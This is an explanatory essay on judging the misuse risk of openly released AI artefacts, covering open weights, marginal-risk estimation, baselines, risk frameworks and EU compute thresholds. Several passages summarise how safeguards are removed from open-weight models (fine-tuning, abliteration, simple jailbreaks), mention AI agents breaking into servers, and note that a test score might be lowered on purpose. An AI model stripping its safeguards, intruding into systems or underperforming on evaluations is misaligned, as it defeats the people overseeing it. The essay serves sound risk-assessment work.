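# Which kinds of AI work can be released openly with little risk of misuse

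## What can be opened in AI, and why some releases are disputed

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish some of their work for anyone to download and keep the rest private. A set of test questions, or a model that forecasts the weather, is little help to someone who wants to do harm. The most capable language models can help an intruder break into a computer network, and a developer who has published one cannot take it back. People disagree about much of the work between these cases, partly because "open AI" can mean different things.

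### The parts of an AI project

Most AI projects centre on a model, a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers learned from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. During training, software runs the model on many examples, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. The project produces several artefacts, which are individual items that the developer can release or withhold.

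| Artefact | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training has set, also called parameters | Run the model and train it further |
| Architecture | The design of the network that the weights fill | Build an untrained model of the same design |
| Training data | The text, images or measurements from which the model learned | Check what went into the model, or train a different one |
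| Training code | The programs that prepare the data and adjust the weights | Repeat the training, given data and enough computing power |
| Training method | The recipe behind the code, usually set out in a paper | Write a new version and apply it to other models |
| Benchmark | A set of test tasks with a way of scoring the answers | Measure and compare models |
| Surrounding tools | Software for running models, filtering their output or connecting them to other programs | Operate models already to hand |

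*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, makes finer distinctions. For example, it separates weights into base weights, checkpoints saved partway through training, versions adapted to a particular task, and compressed copies.

A developer can release any of these parts without the others. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, along with a technical report and some of its infrastructure software, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. DeepMind described the design of Flamingo, a model that interprets images, in a 2022 paper but never let outsiders use the model.

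What outsiders can do with an AI model depends on which parts of it are released. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) groups these parts by purpose: access to the model, material for analysing its risks, and material for building a copy. The groups overlap, since the full training data is useful for both analysis and copying. The weights matter most for misuse because they are the product of training. Someone with the training code but not the weights would still have to pay the full cost of training, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

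### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. The weights of a closed model stay on the company's computers, and users send requests to the model through an app or another program.

Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", a label that *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) rejects as false promotion. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly in its Open Source AI Definition. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled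 person to build a substantially equivalent system.

As a compromise, the rule on data lets a developer withhold data it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, as long as it fully describes that data. Critics think this is too lenient, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the term "fully open source" for releases that include the training data itself.

Few well-known models meet even the milder standard. In September 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases, none with the data recipe that the definition requires, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Some models, such as Meta's Llama, also have restrictive licences. So when journalists write that a company has "open-sourced" a powerful model, they usually mean that people can download the weights.

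### Why released weights cause dispute

Nobody can recall weights once the public has downloaded them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can get the files from someone who saved or reposted them. A company that finds a flaw in its closed model can fix it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Anyone who finds the flaw useful will keep the old version.

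Users can also remove the refusals that developers build in. Companies train their general-purpose models to decline harmful requests, such as one for a nerve gas recipe. The effects of that training are stored in the weights, so someone who has the weights can undo them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, in this case examples of compliance with harmful requests. Another technique, abliteration, removes the refusal behaviour directly. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, though many of these are presumably variants of the same few originals.

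Often an attacker needs no such skill. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against safeguarded versions of Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they were comparing a competitor's product with their own. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells no models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that safeguards hardly impeded its testing of two other open-weight models. When one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

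Attackers also defeat the safeguards on closed models at a high rate. The advantage of a closed model is that the company can put separate filters between the user and the model that the user cannot delete, and can ban people who keep trying to get past the safeguards.

A developer can ban people for misuse only if it can see what they do with its model, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot. Requests to a closed model pass through the company's systems, which is how Anthropic discovered accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic then banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News. If the same exchange took place on a private machine running Kimi K3, Moonshot would never learn of it.

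Releasing model weights also has large benefits. Because training is so expensive, most universities, small companies and poorer countries can work with advanced AI only if someone else publishes a model they can adapt, perhaps to handle a minority language or draft medical notes. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and never send patient data to another company. AISI adds that a provider cannot alter or withdraw a model that the user already holds, and that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to weights. Open-weight models can also cost less to use. On one test of command-line work, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored within a point of the closed Claude Opus 4.7 at less than a fifth of the cost per test, according to figures Tom's Hardware took from Mozilla. And when more people examine a model, someone is more likely, though not certain, to find its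 faults.

### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026 AI companies argued publicly over these points. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and several industry leaders spoke out against it (Fortune, 2026). On 24 July a coalition of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which was added later. He also noted that Anthropic was absent.

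The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They conceded "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of weights once they release them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models to detect and rehearse attacks. They added that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, since someone can steal or misuse it, and that open weights let many researchers examine models, find their weaknesses and build protections.

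Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed with many of the letter's claims about access, competition and customer control.

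The two sides therefore agree on a good deal. Neither wants to prohibit open weights as a category, and both accept that a release is permanent. The signatories defend open-weight models in general, including the harmless ones, and Amodei explicitly endorses the harmless ones. Their agreement is more informative than either position alone because both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia and Microsoft sell chips and computing services that open models run on.

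They disagree about models that do have dangerous capabilities, mainly about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought attackers were at least as likely as defenders to benefit more. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence takes years to develop and deliver even when things go as well as they did with the US COVID-19 vaccine programme. He wanted developers to settle such questions by testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

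In computer security, the evidence since then is mixed. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack and blocked it. The signatories had a similar situation in mind. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers benefit in such cases when defenders are slow to act, as they often are. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

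These are single cases, so they do not show which side gains more overall, but they suggest that the answer depends on how fast defenders can act. If so, Amodei's argument is stronger for biology than for software, where a fix can reach millions of machines within days.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The dispute matters more because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a common index of abilities. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the true frontier is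 probably larger.

Other general estimates are close to this. Epoch AI put the average lag from January to late May 2026 at four months. In computer security the gap looks wider. AISI measured four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate of six to seven months on different tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that tighter American chip controls and measures to stop developers from training on the outputs of closed models could widen the gap, leaving Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

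The lag gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous skill, their developers can offer it first to people who repair software. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and the selected organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important programs, according to Fasano and colleagues. The lag also affects a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and information. Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.5 terabytes and need a cluster of specialised processors, so most individuals can't run the model, but a well-funded group or anyone who can rent the machines can.

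This dispute concerns large general-purpose models, which are a small part of what AI developers publish. Developers who release a benchmark or a training method also give up control of it permanently, but a benchmark has no refusals to remove, and there is little reason to monitor the users of a model that can only forecast rain. Neither Amodei nor the signatories listed the releases that both would call harmless. Which artefacts belong on that list, and how could a developer tell before publishing them?

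## How to tell whether a release is low-risk

A developer can start by estimating the marginal risk of a release, which is the risk it adds beyond what is already available. A language model that describes a dangerous virus adds little danger if Wikipedia has the same description. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for judging open-weight models by their marginal risk. The method draws on threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. It works just as well for a dataset or a piece of code.

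1. Threat: name the harm, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is likely to be. A lone hacker and a state agency use different methods.
2. Existing risk: estimate how much of this harm people already do without the artefact.
3. Existing defences: list what already holds the harm down, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Added risk: look for evidence that the artefact makes things worse, given the existing risk and defences.
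5. Ease of defending: consider which new defences people could build, perhaps with the artefact itself.
6. Uncertainty: write down the assumptions, including those about how the technology will change.

Developers often put too little work into the first step, which is describing the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests that before testing begins they describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise one company may test whether its model helps a novice while another tests whether it helps a trained chemist, and nobody can compare the results.

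Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this, there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for it, and defenders could run the same models with better access to their own systems. But they thought open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but open image models needed little skill, ran on a laptop and could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Such images had already harmed people, and good defences were hard to find.

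The first answer now looks weak. It rested on the explicit assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, and the Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 produced in October 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. A verdict from this method therefore needs a date, and someone has to repeat the exercise as models improve.

The same paper reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. Those studies could not show either that open models had increased the risk or that the models were safe.

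### Putting the comparison into numbers

The steps can be condensed into a formula:

*net added harm = attempts × (success rate with the artefact − success rate without it) × loss per success − harm that defenders prevent because they have it too*

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without AI, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimating the risk with it. The result should be an amount of harm rather than a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

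The first three terms are multiplied together, so the added harm is close to zero if any one of them is. A weather model does not raise the success rate of any likely crime, so it hardly matters how many criminals download it. With biological weapons, the loss could be so large that even a tiny rise in the success rate matters. The formula assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If a release leads new people to try, their attempts count at the full success rate, not just the rise in it, because they would otherwise have done nothing.

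An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the last term. Suppose a developer plans to publish a tool that finds flaws in the software hospitals use to book appointments. Attackers make 100 attempts a month, or 1,200 a year, and each success costs a hospital $100,000. The tool raises the success rate from 2% to 5%, which means 60 successful attacks a year instead of 24. If the defenders do nothing, the tool adds 1,200 × 0.03 × $100,000 = $3.6 million of harm in the first year.

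But the company that makes the booking software can run the tool too. Suppose it finds the flaws, which it would otherwise have missed that year, and its fix stops every later attack.

| When hospitals install the fix | Successful attacks in the year | Harm prevented by defenders | Net added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | $0 | $3.6 million |
| After 9 months | 45 | $1.5 million | $2.1 million |
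| After 2 months | 10 | $5 million | −$1.4 million |

The tool and the attackers are the same in every row. The release does more good than harm only if hospitals install the fix within about five months. The developer could improve the odds by giving the tool to the software company a few months before everyone else.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but a developer can often tell whether they favor attackers or defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list factors to look for. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have got the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. They gain most when they can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Defenders gain most when many people will work on a fix, when a good fix is possible, and when it is easy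 to spread.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions, but flaws in locks do not. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The researcher knew of no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system, and the locks could not be fixed by a download, as software can.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to advanced general-purpose models and tentatively concludes that openness will increasingly favour attackers. It argues that people can remove safeguards, that users may never install fixes, and that developers understand too little about how their models work to repair them easily or, often, fully.

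Most of these reasons concern faults in the model itself. They are weaker when the model finds faults in something else, such as a browser, whose maker can repair it for everyone. They are also weak for artefacts that have no safeguards to remove. Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had done more good than harm up to 2023, but expected the balance to vary with the model, its use and the parts released.

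### Three things the formula leaves out

A developer could fill in every term of the formula honestly and still get the wrong answer, because attackers may use a different artefact from the one the developer tested.

People who misuse a released artefact may modify it first. Seger and colleagues warn that people can easily modify specialised AI tools for chemistry and biology to design new toxins. Modifying a model is cheaper than building one from nothing. By their estimate, the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. So the success rate in the formula should be the rate after the cheapest harmful modification, and a developer has to ask how cheaply someone could repurpose the artefact.

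People may also combine a released tool with another model. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a tester used it to devise the formula of a new molecule and order the substance to the tester's home. Seger and colleagues cite this as a sign of what could happen when people connect narrow scientific tools to a general model. The general model plans how to use the narrow tool's specialist ability, so testing each alone can miss the danger. A tool that is harmless when combined with today's models could also become useful to an attacker when a better model comes out.

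Lastly, a release is less risky if the developer could undo a mistake. If a benchmark contains wrong answers, the developer can publish a corrected version and researchers can rerun their tests. Published weights can't be recalled, whereas a developer who waits can still publish later. If the possible loss is large, this is a reason to demand a wide margin of safety before release.

The formula also leaves out the benefits of a release other than security. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same gap, and that it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of. A release that adds some harm may still be worth making if it helps enough researchers or patients, but it only counts as *low-risk* if that trade-off hardly arises.

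### The creeping baseline

The comparisons so far all depend on the baseline, which is the situation without the artefact. Developers can choose a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or a moving one that includes every model already released. With a moving baseline, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose developers treat a rise of half a percentage point in attackers' success rate as negligible. Ten releases could then raise the rate from the 2% in the hospital example to 7%, above the 5% reached with the tool, even though each release passed the test.

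*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that companies often do not make clear which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope". Risk builds up faster with more developers. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, they add 10% together, according to the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*.

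Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the safety policies of at least six large developers allowed some comparison with competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for instance, let it relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Williams and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where a company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more people.

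They also question the claim that a second dangerous model adds no risk beyond the first. For misuse, that holds only if attackers know about the first model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes how the company assessed the risk of releasing the weights of two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company mainly wanted to know whether they would add material risk "beyond what existing open-weights models already pose". It ran its own tests on weapons, hacking and other misuse, and four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then measured how much they could help with weapons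 and cyberattacks. Even those versions were only about as capable as open-weight models already available, so the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines partly recognised the problem. It wrote that matching existing models was "important but not sufficient", and it considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or its ease of use and customisation, would make harmful abilities easier to reach. But all the results it reported compare Inkling with other open-weight models. They show that Inkling is no worse than those models, but not how dangerous those models are. The company also described no test of Inkling working together with another model, the condition that Williams and colleagues thought least likely to hold.

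Withholding Inkling would have achieved little. Attackers would still have had models at least as strong, and everyone else would have lost a useful one. If Inkling had been judged against the technology of 2023, it would have been blamed for abilities that other companies had already made public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns that fixed baselines could put developers at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

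This is a sound defence of one release, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set aside the argument that someone else will publish anyway and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, a strict version of the rule Thinking Machines used does fairly well. If every developer released only models no more dangerous than those already out, the level of dangerous ability would stay roughly where it was. It would rise if developers allowed themselves to go slightly beyond that level, or if their tests were too crude to detect that they had, and a word like "material" leaves room for both.

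A developer can avoid much of the trouble by reporting both comparisons. The moving baseline shows whether withholding the model would make anyone safer. The fixed one shows how much risk the whole field has added. If that total is too high, the remedy has to include better defences or an agreement among developers, because one company withholding its models will not reduce it. Many smaller releases are low-risk by either baseline. A typical set of test questions, for example, would add almost nothing to an attacker's chances even in a world without modern AI.

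### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a method designed for open-weight releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to judge four dimensions together. These dimensions correspond roughly to the terms of the formula.

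| Dimension | What the developer examines | Nearest terms in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will run the model, and under what oversight | Attempts, loss per success |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, and with what resources | Attempts, success rate |
| Enabling capability | The most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights after fine-tuning | Success rate with the artefact |
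| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Harm prevented, loss per success |

The third dimension covers whether a model can be modified cheaply. For the second, Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four levels, from ordinary users to groups with resources like a developer's own, and note that attackers at different levels can help one another. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result, and then people with no special skill can download it. An assessment that considers only what a novice could do alone would therefore understate the risk.

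A larger difference from the formula is that the four dimensions measure a total. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb, regardless of what other companies have already published. Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing a model with existing tools, but they warn that small increases can compound over successive releases and want developers to review the running total. Reviewing the total addresses the creeping baseline better than a comparison with rivals does. But it relies on what they call "holistic judgment", without numbers, so two developers could examine the same model and disagree.

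The judgement places a model in one of three zones. The developer withholds a model in the red zone and releases one in the yellow zone in stages or to vetted users. The developer can release the weights of a model in the green zone to everyone, because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the published model and any modified versions people might make.

Z.ai's record shows how hard the middle zone is to manage. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of careful staging, since vetted security partners examined it before the company published the weights in August 2026. But the same model was used in the Firefox attacks, and Anthropic's researchers easily bypassed its safeguards. Staging gave defenders a head start, which matters a lot in the hospital example, but it offered no protection once that head start was over.

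The framework covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, and Tse and colleagues want lighter rules for models well below it. Their definition of the green zone can be extended to smaller artefacts with an explicit baseline, which is what attackers can do without modern AI. A release is low-risk if it would add little to that baseline, even if attackers modify it cheaply and combine it with other available tools. Some artefacts that fail this test may still be worth releasing because defenders can use them sooner and more effectively than attackers, but that argument needs evidence of how quickly defenders act.

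### Favouring protective technology

If the defenders' speed can decide whether a release does harm, it matters which technologies arrive first. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to come before new weapons. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in the forum post *Differential technological development*, names funding as one way to influence the order.

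In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for a related idea he called "defensive acceleration". He put more weight on building protective technology quickly than on holding dangerous technology back, and he preferred protection that does not put a central authority in charge. Open release suits this preference because anyone can run a published defence without permission.

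For a developer, the principle means releasing protective artefacts first and most widely. These can be hard to identify because protection and attack often depend on the same ability. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) gives several examples. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles can strike first with less fear of retaliation, and a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Bostrom's 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies included surveillance and superintelligence, though Nielsen suspects that few people today would include superintelligence. He has found that well-informed people often think it is obvious whether a technology is protective, but give opposite answers.

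His doubts are mainly about the distant effects of technologies that do not exist yet. He thinks the answer is often reasonably clear for existing ones, such as fire-resistant building materials. This is some reassurance for developers, who usually have a finished artefact they can test. But some AI systems are still ambiguous. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model designed to write fake news, to study the threat and help people build defences. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that the team published the code for building the model, at first shared the largest version only with researchers who asked for it, and released it to everyone several months later. A disinformation campaign could have used the same files to produce fake news.

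So even when a tool is meant to protect people, its developer has to compare how much a release would help defenders and attackers. A program that detects fake text is more useful to defenders than one that writes it, although forgers can run their text through the detector and revise it until it passes. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers favor defenders by putting extra work into defensive tools and guidance, publishing those, and sharing the riskier parts only with other scientists.

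## Telling narrow systems from general ones

How easily someone can misuse a released model depends largely on what it has learned beyond its intended task. A *narrow* model is one that its developer trained for a single task or kind of data and that is hard to adapt to unrelated tasks. A weather model is narrow because it has learned how pressure, wind and temperature change, which doesn't help anyone write a phishing email. A *general-purpose* model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and people can adapt it to many more.

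A general system need not be advanced. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats the most capable models, often called frontier models, as a subset of general-purpose models. A small chatbot that writes clumsy poems, passable translations and simple programs is general. A chess program that beats every human is still narrow, because it only plays chess.

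### Four things people call narrow

Companies call AI products narrow for several reasons, and most of them stop mattering once the weights are public.

| What is narrow | Example | Can someone with the weights get around it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task | A language model sold only for drafting medical notes | Yes, by using it for something else |
| The interface | A shop's chatbot with instructions to discuss only orders | Yes, by running the model without the instructions |
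| The training data | A model that has seen only protein sequences | Sometimes, by training it on other data |
| The latent ability | A weather model that has learned nothing useful for other work | Only by training it almost from the start |

The definition of a narrow model depends on latent ability, which means everything a model could do with the right prompt or a little further training, including things it never does as released.

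A shop might build its chatbot on a general language model and instruct it to discuss only deliveries and refunds. The shop's software adds these instructions as text to each conversation, so they are not in the weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a similar distinction from the European Union's AI Act, under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the shop's additions and can ask it about anything.

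Even without the weights, users can sometimes get around a narrow interface and use the general model behind it. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, ran on a customised version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) report in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* that players found prompts that gave them access to all of GPT-3's abilities.

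Fine-tuning a general model for medicine usually changes its weights only slightly. Suppose a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are chunks of text about the length of a short word, and a developer trains it on another 1 billion tokens of medical text. That adds one token for every 15,000 in the original training data. The model gets better at medicine and keeps most of its ability in programming, chemistry and persuasion. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, accepts that a model can remain general after fine-tuning has made it especially good at one task.

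The medical model may get worse at some other tasks, but someone with the weights can often restore the lost abilities. Tse and colleagues note that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo even deliberate attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

Training data is a better guide to a model's latent abilities than its task or interface. But those abilities depend on what the model had to learn in order to do well in training, which can be broader or narrower than the data suggests. A model trained only on medical journals also learns English, statistics and a good deal of chemistry. A transcription model may be trained on recordings about every subject and learn little except which sounds match which words.

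### The European Commission's test

The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, so companies need to know which models qualify. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it gives no way to measure either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give developers a three-step test.

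1. Estimate the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, written in FLOP (floating-point operations). The threshold is 10^23 FLOP, or 1 followed by 23 zeros.
2. Check the outputs. The ones that count are language, as text or speech, and images or video made from text descriptions. Computer code counts as text.
3. Look for an exception. A model that passes the first two steps is normally general, but not if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that fails them is still general if it can in fact do a wide range of tasks well.

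The Commission treats language as special because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other type of output allows so much. It set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP, the compute that developers typically use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The draft threshold was 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it after deciding that the Act was not meant to cover the smaller models among its reference cases, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research.

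The guidelines also describe several large models that do not qualify, most of them trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model that transcribes speech passes the first two steps because it is large enough and produces text, but the Commission excludes it at the third if transcription is all it does well. The same applies to models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose music. Models that play chess or video games, or simulate the weather, fail at the second step because they produce none of the listed outputs, and their narrow range of tasks supports the same conclusion.

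These exclusions depend on what the model can do, not on what its developer built it for. If a company made a transcription service by fine-tuning a general language model that could still answer questions and write code, the exclusion would not apply.

The test is still in force. *EU AI Act News* (July 2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the same threshold after that summer's amendments to the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission's *General FAQ* calls the criterion "not an absolute rule".

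### Estimating training compute

For most language models a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

*training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does for each parameter on each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, the developer should count only those.

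Take a model with 7 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

This is just under the Commission's threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens is well over it:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The second model is only slightly larger but used more than eight times as much compute, nearly all because it was trained on more text. Two of the Commission's examples show this effect more clearly. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with 600 million parameters, about a sixth as many, comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

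The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the true figure for the 7-billion-parameter model could be as high as 1.1 × 10^23, which is above the threshold. Users would not notice any difference between a model just below the threshold and one just above it. A model of this size trained on ordinary web text can hold a conversation, summarise a letter and write a short program, so it is general in the everyday sense even if it falls below the threshold.

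A developer who knows how long training ran can instead estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips reached. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours. At 300 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% use, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

Many universities and small companies could afford this much compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, counting only chip rental for the final training run. At the same rate, 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

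### How much compute reveals

Lawmakers also use training compute to identify general models that may be dangerous. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm, and requires its provider to assess and reduce that risk. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

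Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and the firm that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. With a given training method, a developer can't cut compute without making the model less capable, but it might be able to lower a test score on purpose.

The amount of compute used to train a model is a poor guide to its risk. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting data. Lower loss usually brings greater ability, and greater ability usually brings more risk, but each of these links is imperfect. Some abilities appear suddenly as loss falls, and the harm a model does depends on who uses it and how well society can defend itself.

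In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that fixed compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude measure. But they reply that existing laws mostly use it to identify models that need closer examination, and that the developer's precautions should depend on what that examination finds.

Their reply works better for regulators than for a developer deciding whether to publish weights. A regulator who overlooks a dangerous closed model can still act later, but nobody can recall published weights. A low figure is therefore weak evidence that a release is safe.

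Compute thresholds have also become less reliable over time. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of training a model to reason through problems step by step. For OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, this probably took less than 10% of the compute used for the initial training of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. If a small amount of such training adds a lot of ability, a model can stay under a threshold and still have the abilities the threshold was meant to catch. More efficient training methods have the same effect.

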